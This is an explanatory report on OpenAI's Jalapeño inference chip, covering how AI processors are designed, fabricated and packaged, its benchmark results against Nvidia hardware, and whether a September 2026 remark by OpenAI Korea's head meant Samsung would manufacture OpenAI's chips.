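# OpenAI's September 2026 statement on Samsung and its next-generation AI processors

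## How an AI processor is designed, made and assembled

At a press conference in Seoul on 9 September 2026, Harrison Kim, the general manager of OpenAI Korea, said that OpenAI had made some of its best progress with Samsung Electronics in "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Kim gave no details, according to Yang's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*. The phrase could refer to several kinds of work, because several companies work together to make an AI processor and Samsung is in most of the businesses involved.

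An AI processor, or accelerator, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, runs its models on accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers. In June 2026 it unveiled its own, Jalapeño, which is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), a chip designed for one kind of work. At least five companies are involved in taking Jalapeño from first idea to data centre.

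### Architecture: deciding what the chip is for

A chip's architects decide how many arithmetic units it has, how much memory sits near them, and how data moves between the two. OpenAI did this work itself for Jalapeño, which it described as designed from scratch, based on what it knew of its future models and the software that serves them to users (OpenAI, 2026).

Much of a chip's design depends on whether it will train models or run them. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The chip repeatedly processes huge batches of text, measures the error in the model's predictions, traces that error back through the model and adjusts the weights. It has to store many intermediate results, and thousands of chips must exchange their corrections at every step. But no user is waiting for any single result, so the operator can schedule the work to keep the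 arithmetic units busy.

Inference means running a trained model, whose weights no longer change, to answer requests while users wait. OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) divides inference into two phases with different bottlenecks. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move from memory to the arithmetic units.

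Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate text, because to produce each new token the chip must read the weights that the model uses for it. Suppose those weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 10 terabytes a second. One user then gets at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the chip multiplies. When the chip serves many users together, it can use each reading of the weights for all of them, though they may wait longer. OpenAI's engineers presented a limit of this kind at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. For 128 Jalapeño chips working together, bandwidth alone would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second per user, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The engineers acknowledged that the real system falls well below that, since moving data between memory, cores and chips also takes time.

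An architect who knows that a chip will only do inference can design around these limits. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* infers from OpenAI's patents that Jalapeño loads weights into its multiplying units and holds them there while the input streams past. This saves the energy of moving the same weights repeatedly, which matters most in inference, where the weights never change. But Jalapeño handles only inference, while Nvidia's Rubin processors handle both training and inference (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Remarks about OpenAI's "chips" therefore concern only part of the company's computing, and OpenAI says it will keep deploying accelerators from Nvidia and other suppliers for both kinds of work.

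### From a description to a layout

Engineers next write the architecture as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies what every part of the chip does at each tick of its clock. The team eventually freezes the code. OpenAI's engineers said at Hot Chips that they were making major changes up to the day of the freeze, and that they had used the company's own AI models to improve the circuits. One improvement reduced the area of the matrix unit, the block that does most of the multiplication, by 10 per cent.

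Physical design turns the code into a layout that sets the positions of billions of transistors and the wires between them. Engineers must then check that signals arrive on time and that no region overheats. Broadcom, an American chip company, did this work for Jalapeño, which OpenAI calls "silicon implementation". Broadcom has done similar work on Google's accelerators, and it reuses blocks of logic from one customer's chip to the next. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* lists that reuse among the likely reasons for the project's speed.

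Physical design is also the stage that ties a chip to a manufacturer. Engineers draw the layout for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with a name such as 3nm or 2nm that is more a label than a measurement. Each company's version of a node has its own design rules for how close two wires may run and what shapes a transistor may take, and its own set of ready-made circuits. Samsung therefore can't use a layout for the 3nm node at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Jalapeño, as it stands, even though Samsung has a 3nm node too. The RTL is much easier to carry over.

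When the layout is finished, the design team sends it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. OpenAI says Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is a record for a high-performance ASIC. ServeTheHome's account of the conference talk counts the nine months from the first RTL and dates the architectural concept to late 2024. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) counts about sixteen months, from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Tom's Hardware says designing an ASIC from scratch usually takes eighteen months to two years. The sixteen-month count is probably the fairer comparison, and it is still shorter than usual.

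### Wafers, dies and yield

A foundry is a company, or a division of one, that makes chips others have designed. TSMC is the largest. It does two separate jobs for OpenAI, processing the wafers and packaging the finished chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*.

The foundry makes many copies of a chip at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. It first turns the chip's layout into a set of masks, patterned plates that act as stencils. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto the wafer, other machines deposit or etch away material, and the cycle repeats layer by layer for weeks or months. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, pieces that each carry one copy of the chip.

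The machine exposes the wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle can be at most about 858 square millimetres. This is called the reticle limit, and it is the usual maximum size for a die. Tom's Hardware estimated from a photograph that Jalapeño's main die is close to the limit, at 25.46 by 33 millimetres, or about 840 square millimetres.

Big dies are expensive because fewer fit on a wafer and each is more likely to have a defect. Dividing the wafer's area by Jalapeño's 840 square millimetres gives 84, but rectangular dies can't fill the curved edge, and the standard approximation gives about 60. Defects reduce the yield, which is the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to use. If defects land at random, the chance that a die of area *A* has none is e^(−*AD*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. At an illustrative rate of one defect per ten square centimetres,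 90 per cent of one-square-centimetre dies would have no defects, compared with 43 per cent of dies of Jalapeño's size, or about 26 of the 60 on a wafer.

Designers reduce this loss by building in spares. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño's cores and memory channels allow for yield harvesting, which means a die with a faulty core can still go into service with that core switched off. The share of usable dies can therefore be much higher than the share of flawless ones, and a yield figure means little unless the reader knows which share it measures.

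The first version of a chip is rarely the final one. Engineers test the early chips, find faults and possible improvements, and send the foundry a revised version, or stepping. OpenAI measured its published results on the first stepping, A0. By late August 2026 the second, B0, was in TSMC's factory, and Shan and colleagues expected it to deliver about 25 per cent more performance per watt. Accounts differ on how long the first round took. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI's team had had physical chips for only three months by late August, which would mean a wait of about half a year after tape-out, but the timeline presented at Hot Chips had OpenAI's coding model running on the chip in early 2026.

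### Memory, packaging and testing

A processor die is far too small to hold a large model's weights, so accelerators keep them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory dies, with vertical connections running through the stack and a base die at the bottom that manages data traffic. Jalapeño uses six stacks of HBM4, the newest generation in accelerators on the market.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate HBM manufacturing. All three have already committed their capacity through 2027, according to TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026), so a chip designer with plenty of processor dies may still be short of memory to put beside them. As that title indicates, Samsung reportedly supplies Jalapeño's HBM4. As early as March, Reuters' *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project* (2026) relayed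 a Korean newspaper's report that Samsung planned to supply 12-layer stacks for OpenAI's first processor. Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, say only that Samsung is the "likely" supplier. Samsung says it cannot confirm information about customers.

HBM is fast because thousands of very fine wires connect it to the processor, but these wires work only over a few millimetres, and an ordinary circuit board cannot carry them. Advanced packaging instead joins the compute die and the memory stacks in a single package, on a base with wiring almost as fine as a chip's own. TSMC's version is called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Because the wires must be short, the stacks have to fit around the processor's edge, which limits how much memory it can have. Conventional packages are limited to four, six or eight stacks, according to Wccftech's *OpenAI Patent Reveals Custom AI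 Chip With 20 HBM Stacks*. The OpenAI patent it describes proposes small silicon bridges that would extend the wires' reach from 6 to 16 millimetres.

Jalapeño's package also holds a smaller die for input and output. TSMC makes this die on N3E and the compute die on N3P, two variants of its 3nm node. The package is also a separate design, and the November 2025 tape-out covered the whole CoWoS assembly as well as the silicon on top.

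Probes check each die before packaging, because packaging a faulty processor die would mean scrapping six good memory stacks along with it. Further tests after packaging catch damage from assembly. The customer then has to establish that the chip works reliably across many units and over long periods, a stage called production qualification. OpenAI was still at this stage in August 2026, although engineering samples had been running its models in the laboratory since before the June announcement.

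### Boards and racks

Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, supplies the boards and racks and assembles them into a system. Shan and colleagues describe trays of eight Jalapeño chips, with sixteen trays to a rack, or 128 accelerators per rack. A second rack beside it holds ordinary processors from AMD, which send work to the accelerators. Together, the two racks draw roughly 160 kilowatts.

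Broadcom also supplies the networking. A large model does not fit on one chip, so the accelerators constantly exchange data through Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switches, which can link sixteen racks, or 2,048 chips, into a single system. OpenAI planned the first installations for the end of 2026, in data centres run by Microsoft and other partners.

### Where Samsung fits

TSMC makes and packages other companies' chips and sells no memory or processors of its own. If Kim had spoken of "joint production" with TSMC, the meaning would have been clear.

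Samsung Electronics makes phones and televisions, and it also has a semiconductor division. Its sustainability report, *삼성전자 지속가능경영보고서 2026* (2026), lists the division's three businesses as Memory, Foundry and System LSI. Memory makes HBM and more ordinary kinds of memory. Foundry competes with TSMC to manufacture chips that other firms design. System LSI designs Samsung's own chips, including processors for phones. Samsung also offers advanced packaging that can join a processor to HBM, much as CoWoS does. A customer could in principle bring Samsung an architecture and receive a finished package that includes the memory. Another customer might buy only memory, and both could truthfully say that they work with Samsung on their chips.

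Memory brought in about 96 per cent of the division's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or 140.7 trillion won of 147.1 trillion (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*). It is also the business with a documented tie to OpenAI. In October 2025 OpenAI announced partnerships with Samsung and the SK group, the parent of SK hynix, to increase the supply of advanced memory for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

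Samsung's memory and foundry businesses also contribute to the same products. The base die under a stack of HBM4 is a logic chip, closer to a processor than to memory, and sales of base dies helped lift the foundry's results that same quarter. If the press is right that Samsung supplies Jalapeño's memory, Samsung's foundry very probably already makes some of the silicon in every Jalapeño package, while TSMC makes the processor.

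## OpenAI's own chips: Jalapeño and the two generations after it

In January 2024 Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was trying to raise billions of dollars for a worldwide network of chip factories, which established manufacturers would run. A month later the Wall Street Journal put the sum at five to seven trillion dollars. By October 2024, according to Reuters, OpenAI had dropped the plan, at least for the time being, because the factories would cost too much and take too long to build. It was working with Broadcom on a chip design instead and had secured capacity at TSMC for production in 2026. Its chip team then had about twenty people, led by engineers who had worked on Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) accelerators.

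Around the start of September 2024, Taiwanese newspapers reported that OpenAI had booked capacity on A16, a TSMC node beyond 2nm then due to enter production in the second half of 2026. They expected OpenAI's chips to start on TSMC's 3nm family and move to A16 later. Jalapeño's compute die does use N3P, a 3nm-family node, but the move to A16 remains unconfirmed. OpenAI gave no node for its later chips when it described its roadmap in August 2026, and press accounts of Broadcom's September earnings call don't mention one either. The booking report is two years old and came from unnamed sources, so it is weak evidence about who will make the next chip.

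### The agreement with Broadcom

On 13 October 2025 OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI. The figure measures the electrical power of the installed systems and is roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Broadcom would help develop the chips and supply the networking. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029. The companies said they already had agreements to develop and supply the accelerators, but had signed only a term sheet for the racks, which sets out intended terms before a full contract. They did not disclose the price or which foundry would make the chips.

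On an earnings call in December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, described the 10 gigawatts as an agreement on where the companies were headed. He said most of it would come in 2027 to 2029 and not to expect much in 2026.

OpenAI must also raise the money for these systems before they earn anything, and Broadcom has begun to help. On Broadcom's 2 September 2026 earnings call, its finance chief said the company had partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and its rival Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026). The first $35 billion went to an Anthropic project. SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026) reports that Broadcom is also considering "residual value guarantees" for the two labs. Under such a guarantee, the guarantor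 normally covers part of the loss if the hardware turns out to be worth less than the lenders assumed. Broadcom therefore has an interest in Jalapeño's reputation beyond that of a supplier, and its executives' praise for the chip should be read with that in mind.

### Nine months, sixteen months

OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026, when its laboratory samples were already running at the clock speed and power planned for production. OpenAI promised performance per watt "substantially better" than that of existing chips but gave no figures until the Hot Chips conference on 25 August.

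OpenAI's nine months of development are compatible with the sixteen that Shan and colleagues report, because both periods end at the November 2025 tape-out. Nine months earlier was February 2025, which would be about when engineers began writing RTL. Sixteen months earlier was July 2024, when OpenAI was hiring the team. The architectural concept dates from late 2024, between those two points. CNBC reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Broadcom had been working together for eighteen months, which would put the project's start in about April 2024.

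A summary line at the top of OpenAI's announcement wrongly gives nine months as the time "from design to production". According to the body of the text, the nine months ended at tape-out, and volume production was still months away in August 2026. Another nine months passed between tape-out and the Hot Chips talk, so the same number can also refer to the time OpenAI took to get from a finished layout to published results.

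### Inside Jalapeño

OpenAI has more trouble finding electricity to run accelerators than finding money or floor space for them, according to Shan and colleagues, and it designed Jalapeño to do as much work as possible per watt. The package is rated at 700 watts, and OpenAI measured at most 550 watts of sustained draw on the workloads it tested. Nvidia's current packages are rated at 1,200 watts or more.

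A systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply and add, does most of Jalapeño's arithmetic. Engineers call this array "weight-stationary" because the weights stay in place. For example, a grid of two rows and two columns might hold the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The input 5 travels along the top row and the input 6 along the bottom. Each unit multiplies the passing input by its weight, adds the sum arriving from the unit above, and passes the total down. The first column produces 5 × 1 + 6 × 3 = 23 and the second produces 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34. These two sums are the result of a matrix multiplication. The next pair of inputs can follow immediately behind the first.

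Google's TPUs work in the same way, but Jalapeño can handle smaller blocks of numbers. This matters because a model's tables rarely fit an array exactly. Suppose a table is 300 columns wide (all sizes here are illustrative). An array 256 columns wide needs two passes and uses only 44 of its columns on the second, so on average 59 per cent of the array is in use. An array 64 columns wide needs five passes, but on average 94 per cent of it is in use. Shan and colleagues expect the smaller shapes to let Jalapeño avoid the sudden drops in performance that awkwardly sized tables cause on chips with very large arrays.

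Fast arithmetic doesn't help if the data arrives late. On a GPU, the more general type of processor that Nvidia sells, requests for data pass through a complicated memory system shared by all the cores. The chip hides the delay by giving each core other work in the meantime, but there isn't enough other work when only a few users are waiting for answers. OpenAI's designers therefore divided the cores into groups and the HBM into slices, and gave each group a short, fast path to its own slice. Software places the weights there in advance, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text the model has processed so far in a conversation. The cores combine their partial results over a dedicated low-latency network, and a second, more flexible network on the chip carries everything else.

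Programming a design like this is demanding because the programmer has to decide what goes where. Jalapeño's cores also fetch data through an automatic cache, whereas other AI accelerators mostly use a small memory that software controls directly. The cache avoids some fixed delays, but the chip must request data well before it needs it, and performance becomes harder to predict. To address these difficulties, OpenAI uses its coding model, Codex, to search for fast programs. For selected parts of one model, Codex's programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those of human experts, although OpenAI points out that the gain doesn't apply to the model as a whole. Shan and colleagues think the approach is promising but note the risk that a high theoretical limit may be difficult to reach with real programs.

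Jalapeño's six stacks of HBM4 hold 216 gibibytes and deliver 15.4 terabytes a second. Each stack therefore holds 36 gibibytes, or twelve layers of 3 gibibytes, which agrees with press reports of 12-layer stacks from Samsung. Each of a stack's 2,048 data wires carries about 10 gigabits a second. Shan and colleagues give a figure of 9.6 for the HBM4 in Nvidia's Rubin processors, and they report that Jalapeño has the highest memory bandwidth per watt of the accelerators they compared.

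Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate pools of chips, but OpenAI decided against this. The ratio of reading (prefill) to writing (decode) varies during the day, and it has shifted a great deal as people have moved from asking questions to running agents, which read far more than they write. With a fixed split, a surge of long prompts leaves the decode chips idle while requests queue for the prefill chips. Splitting also means sending the KV cache across the network between the phases. Every Jalapeño does both jobs and switches off the blocks that the current phase doesn't need. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that an operator with large and very steady demand could still do better with two pools.

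The network is also designed to keep data close. Each chip can send 600 gigabytes a second to the other 127 in its rack and 200 gigabytes a second to chips elsewhere in the 2,048-chip domain. A full domain has 432 tebibytes of HBM, far more than present models need. Kimi K2.5, one of the models OpenAI tested, has a trillion weights, which take up about half a terabyte at four bits each. OpenAI seems to be leaving room for larger models. Shan and colleagues put the network at about 10 per cent of the system's cost and think it could be worth the expense for models of 10 to 20 trillion weights.

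### The benchmark results

OpenAI tested the chip with InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Shan and colleagues' article. Each request has a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and asks for an answer of about 1,000. An operator can set the same machine to serve many users slowly or a few quickly, so InferenceX measures a range of settings. OpenAI ran three models that anyone can download, its own GPT-OSS 120B and two from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5. The comparison systems were Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, both from its Blackwell generation. In each pair of figures below, Jalapeño's comes first.

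| Model | Nvidia system | Most tokens per second per kilowatt | Time to complete a request | Most tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

Jalapeño does between 1.5 and 1.9 times as much work per kilowatt when throughput is the priority, and answers a single user roughly three to four times as fast. OpenAI also published much larger multiples, from 54 to 104, which compare throughput at the highest speed per user that the Nvidia system can reach. To go that fast, the Nvidia system gives up nearly all of its throughput (in the GPT-OSS test it was handling one request at a time), while Jalapeño can still serve many users at the same speed. The figures are real, but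 few operators would run a Blackwell system at that setting.

The throughput column gives tokens per second per kilowatt, so a chip's speed is that figure multiplied by its power rating. On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño handles 19,641 tokens a second per kilowatt and is rated at 0.7 kilowatts, so one chip handles about 13,750 tokens a second. A GB300 package handles 11,781 per kilowatt and is rated at 1.4 kilowatts, so it handles about 16,490. Jalapeño therefore leads by 67 per cent per kilowatt but trails by 17 per cent per chip. On Kimi K2.5 it trails by 23 per cent per chip. On GPT-OSS, where the comparison is with the 1.2-kilowatt GB200, Jalapeño leads even per chip, by 11 per cent.

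On these numbers, an owner with a fixed supply of electricity would choose Jalapeño, because two of them fit within one GB300's power rating and together handle about 27,500 tokens a second. An owner who could get only a fixed number of packages might choose differently. Per unit of processor silicon, Jalapeño is again well ahead, because it has one large compute die and a Blackwell package has two.

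### How far to trust the numbers

OpenAI supplied all the results. SemiAnalysis staff watched runs in OpenAI's lab and checked that the models answered a standard set of math problems as accurately as they do on Nvidia chips, but did not run the full benchmark themselves.

Dividing by rated power is also imperfect because the rating covers only the package, not the host processors, switches and other equipment that an accelerator needs. Jalapeño's pair of racks draws about 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, although each chip is rated at 0.7 kilowatts. Shan and colleagues made a separate comparison using all the power a data centre would take from the grid, and Jalapeño still beat Blackwell in almost every setting. Using rated power may also understate Jalapeño's efficiency, because the chip's measured power stayed more than 20 per cent below its rating. OpenAI published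 no matching measurement for the Nvidia chips, so the size of any correction is unknown.

The table's figures also exclude speculative decoding, a technique most operators would use. A small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which can yield up to eight tokens per pass. OpenAI had not yet set this up on Jalapeño for the benchmark. When it compared Jalapeño without the technique to a GB300 with it, again on DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's lead in throughput per kilowatt shrank to about 1.5 times, according to ServeTheHome. OpenAI expects speculative decoding to make Jalapeño's responses another three to five times faster at the same efficiency.

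A more serious gap is that InferenceX's standard test sends one prompt and gets one answer, while an AI agent goes back and forth dozens of times. The agent's context keeps growing, and the system has to store, find and reload old KV caches. SemiAnalysis has a newer test for this, AgentX, but OpenAI had shown no results from it by late August. Because OpenAI says it built Jalapeño with agents especially in mind, those results would be the best evidence of whether the design succeeded. The three models were also somewhat dated, and Nvidia and AMD had already published AgentX results for larger and more recent ones.

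It is also unclear how closely OpenAI fitted the chip to its own models. Tan explains the results by saying that a chip optimised for one customer's workloads will outperform any GPU. Shan and colleagues call that idea wrong and describe Jalapeño as a general inference chip. The benchmark supports their view, since OpenAI designed Jalapeño without any of the three test models in mind and got all three to run well on it within two months. OpenAI reports an even larger advantage on its own frontier models but gives no figures.

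### Jalapeño against Rubin

Blackwell was the generation in wide use in August 2026, but Nvidia was already starting to ship its successor, Vera Rubin, which like Jalapeño uses HBM4 and TSMC's 3nm node. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fair comparison for Jalapeño, and a much harder one to beat. By their earlier analysis, a Rubin rack does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as a GB200 rack, which uses Blackwell chips.

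The two designs are close in raw arithmetic. A Jalapeño die in the revised B0 version does 13.4 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, and one of the two compute dies in a Rubin package does 17.5 quadrillion. The Rubin die also has a higher power rating, between 900 and 1,150 watts. Jalapeño therefore does about 19 trillion operations a second per watt, and Rubin does 15 to 19 trillion, depending on how hard the owner runs it.

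Shan and colleagues had no Rubin system to test, so they used results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave had published in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though the Rubin figures included speculative decoding and Jalapeño's did not. The two were about equal per dollar of total cost. Part of Jalapeño's cost advantage comes from paying Broadcom's profit margin, which is high but lower than Nvidia's.

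These are early results for both chips, and the software for each will improve. OpenAI's engineers more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput in some settings in under two weeks. But Rubin was reaching customers when OpenAI had only samples of Jalapeño, and Nvidia will have had a year or more to tune Rubin before Jalapeño exists in large numbers. It is too early to know how the two will compare in late 2027, which is the comparison that matters to OpenAI's budget.

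Tan told analysts in September that Jalapeño was "comparable" to Rubin on OpenAI's workloads, which fits this evidence. Tan also said it could run frontier models at half the cost of a GPU, but CRN's account doesn't specify which GPU. If it was a Rubin, the claim conflicts with Shan and colleagues' finding of rough parity, unless Tan was already counting the gains from speculative decoding.

### From samples to gigawatts

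Broadcom said on the same call that it had begun shipping Jalapeño. A week earlier, OpenAI and Shan et al. had written that the chip existed as engineering samples and that its B0 revision was still in TSMC's factory. Broadcom was probably referring to the same early units, which a supplier can count as shipments long before the customer has a working service.

OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of 2026 and greater capacity in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Its partners would collect data on the hardware's reliability until January. Shan and colleagues report that the next target is 100 megawatts and that production will rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year.

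Tan expects OpenAI to deploy about 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027. Beyond that, he expects more than 5 gigawatts from Jalapeño and its successor together. If the second figure is in addition to the first, Broadcom's September 2026 forecast covered a little under two-thirds of the 10 gigawatts in the 2025 agreement. That volume would still make OpenAI the second-largest customer for Broadcom's custom accelerators, after Anthropic, which uses Google's TPUs.

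The 1.3 gigawatts may be hard to reach within the year if most of the chips leave the factory near its end. When analysts asked why Broadcom's forecast was so cautious, Tan said "We can ship significantly more", but wondered whether customers could install the chips on time. The obstacles include unfinished data centres and the supply of memory, which Broadcom doesn't provide to its customers. OpenAI presumably has to arrange its own HBM, which gives it a reason to deal with memory makers directly, whoever fabricates the processor.

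In late September, OpenAI said that Jalapeño was for internal use and would keep the company busy for "a good long time", though it did not rule out a wider release (Roach, 2026, *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*).

### Gen 2 and Gen 3

OpenAI calls the next two chips Gen 2 and Gen 3. At Hot Chips, its engineers said they want Gen 2 to deliver better performance per watt and Gen 3 to make very fast responses economical, largely by getting more out of the memory bandwidth a system already has. They published no specifications for either chip.

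In late August, OpenAI described Gen 2 as "deep in development" and Gen 3 as "taking shape". A week later, Broadcom said OpenAI was preparing to tape out the second-generation chip and working on concepts for the third, according to SiliconANGLE. Broadcom's comments came seven days before Harrison Kim's remarks in Seoul.

Jalapeño's schedule gives a rough idea of how long Gen 2 might take after tape-out. That chip's first deployment is planned for about thirteen months after its tape-out, and most of the chips won't be made until around two years after it. If Gen 2 went to the foundry at the end of 2026 and took as long, its first systems would be running in early 2028 and most of its chips would be made near the end of that year. A more experienced team might be quicker. OpenAI is also using AI for more of the design work. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which OpenAI published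 in November 2026, describes how the company's models improved Jalapeño's circuits and extends the same methods to AMD hardware. But faster design shortens only the work before tape-out, and most of the time after it goes to fabrication, testing and qualification.

Gen 2 is also much closer to manufacture than Gen 3. If tape-out is close, Gen 2's physical design must be nearly complete. That design is specific to one foundry's node, so OpenAI must have chosen the foundry some time before September 2026, although neither OpenAI nor Broadcom has publicly named it. Gen 3 was still a set of concepts, and OpenAI could take it to any foundry with a suitable process.

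## What OpenAI said about Samsung, and which chip it could mean

Harrison Kim (Kim Kyung-hoon) runs the office that OpenAI opened in Seoul in September 2025. The press conference of 9 September 2026 marked the office's first anniversary and was mostly about business in Korea. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to companies, had 28 times as many users there as a year earlier. Kim also talked about advertising and cybersecurity, according to Money Today's *OpenAI marks one year since establishment of Korean subsidiary* (2026).

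*오픈AI코리아 총괄 "韓 기업용 챗GPT 이용자 1년 새 28배 늘어* (안, 2026), published by the Korean news site inews24, reported that Kim called Samsung Electronics one of the largest adopters of ChatGPT in the world. Kim then said that the two companies' cooperation went beyond ChatGPT, and gave next-generation chips and Stargate as examples. Samsung had become so large a customer only in June 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that ChatGPT Enterprise and the coding tool Codex would go to every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and to everyone worldwide in the division that makes phones, televisions and home appliances.

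Yang, reporting for Reuters, quoted more of the remark about chips. Kim described "our joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing" as one of the areas in which OpenAI had made the most progress, and won the most recognition, with Samsung. He did not say which chips he meant or what Samsung's role in them was.

Samsung replied that it could not confirm information related to customers. It would presumably give the same answer whether it had a foundry contract with OpenAI, a memory contract or neither, so the reply is not evidence for any of these.

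### The Korean accounts

Other reporters described something weaker. In Money Today's English version, Kim speaks of "joint research on next-generation chip production", which means research into how to make a chip and doesn't imply that anyone is making one yet. Money Today's text is a machine translation that carries a warning about its accuracy, so it isn't enough reason to reject Reuters' version. But Reuters' sentence is very probably a translation too, since Kim was addressing Korean reporters. Korean often strings nouns together without the small words that show how they relate, so a phrase built from "joint", "production" and "research" could be translated either way.

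Shin (2026), in *Enterprise ChatGPT Use Surges 28-Fold in a Year*, reports another remark by Kim that the international coverage missed. Kim said OpenAI needed "a longer-term approach" to develop its own processing chips and was "engaging in in-depth discussions in that area". Shin presents these as discussions with Samsung. Companies don't usually describe a chip that is about to go into production as under discussion, so this remark is the best evidence from that day that Kim was not describing a manufacturing order.

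The Korean press also gave the subject little space. Samsung's foundry has long trailed TSMC, and an order for OpenAI's processors would have been major business news in Seoul. Yet the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026), in *오픈AI "챗GPT, 韓 '업무 도구' 자리 굳혀…엔터프라이즈 이용자 28배↑*, covered the event without mentioning chip work with Samsung. The Korea Herald reported Kim's general remarks on semiconductors but no Samsung-made processor. 안 gave next-generation chips half a sentence. Reporters who attended the event and cover Samsung professionally apparently did not think they had heard about a foundry deal.

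Kim's emphasis on memory is also less certain than it looks in English, because of a similar translation problem. According to Yang, Kim said that demand for memory chips would keep growing as computing became faster and more complex, which made cooperation with Korean suppliers a priority for the Seoul office. In the transcript published in *삼성·SK와 짓는 '스타게이트 코리아'…오픈AI "예상보다 시간 걸려"* (안, 2026), Kim gives a very similar answer when asked what the spread of AI would mean for Korea's chip industry. Kim predicts continuing demand for "AI 반도체", or AI semiconductors, and says OpenAI is working hard to secure what it needs from the supply chain, but the answer does not include the word "memory". Reuters may have drawn on another remark, or may have reasonably assumed that semiconductors from Korean suppliers meant memory, which is most of what those suppliers sell.

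The chip work did not have to be far along for Kim to list it among the areas of "most progress" with Samsung. His job is to sell OpenAI's products in Korea and look after its partners there, and the occasion called for a list of achievements. Stargate, the other joint project he named, had few visible results. Kim told reporters that it was taking longer than expected because OpenAI's needs had changed since October 2025, and that it was still a little early for an announcement.

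### OpenAI's clarification

On 10 September OpenAI Korea sent Reuters a statement, which Yang added to the story. OpenAI Korea said Kim had been speaking in the context of the companies' existing relationship, including Samsung's use of ChatGPT and a letter of intent from the previous October, and added, "We have nothing new to announce on this front."

Samsung (2025) published an outline of that letter's terms on 1 October 2025. OpenAI signed it with four Samsung companies: the electronics maker, an IT services firm, a construction and trading firm and a shipbuilder. The letter covered data centres, cloud services, ships and semiconductors, and the companies said they would also develop future technologies together in these fields. OpenAI's preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK projected demand for memory equal to 900,000 wafers a month, but Jie (2026) notes in *Altman bets on Samsung,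 SK as AI race intensifies* that this was a production target, not a binding order.

The clarification makes it hard to keep treating Kim's sentence as the announcement of a deal. But OpenAI Korea did not withdraw the words "joint production" or say what they referred to, and it did not deny that Samsung would make a processor. A company with a contract it wanted to keep quiet would also say it had "nothing new to announce." Still, the simplest reading is that Kim was summing up work that had begun under the letter of intent, in terms that sounded more definite in English than he intended.

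### From "working with" to "will make"

By then other outlets had published stronger versions. Yang's headline, *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation*, stayed close to the quotation. TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026) used nearly the same words, suggested in its subtitle that ties "could expand beyond memory", and noted that Kim had not specified Samsung's role. Techzine's *OpenAI and Samsung partner on new AI chips* went further and described the cooperation as a partnership on particular products.

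Tom's Hardware described the cooperation as manufacturing. It wrote in its headline only that the processors "could be made at Samsung", but in its first sentence it reported that Kim had revealed that OpenAI "plans to outsource production of at least some of its processors to Samsung Foundry". In the sentence Reuters quoted, Kim mentioned neither an outsourcing plan nor Samsung Foundry. Tom's Hardware did add the condition "if the information is accurate" before arguing that OpenAI must need very large volumes.

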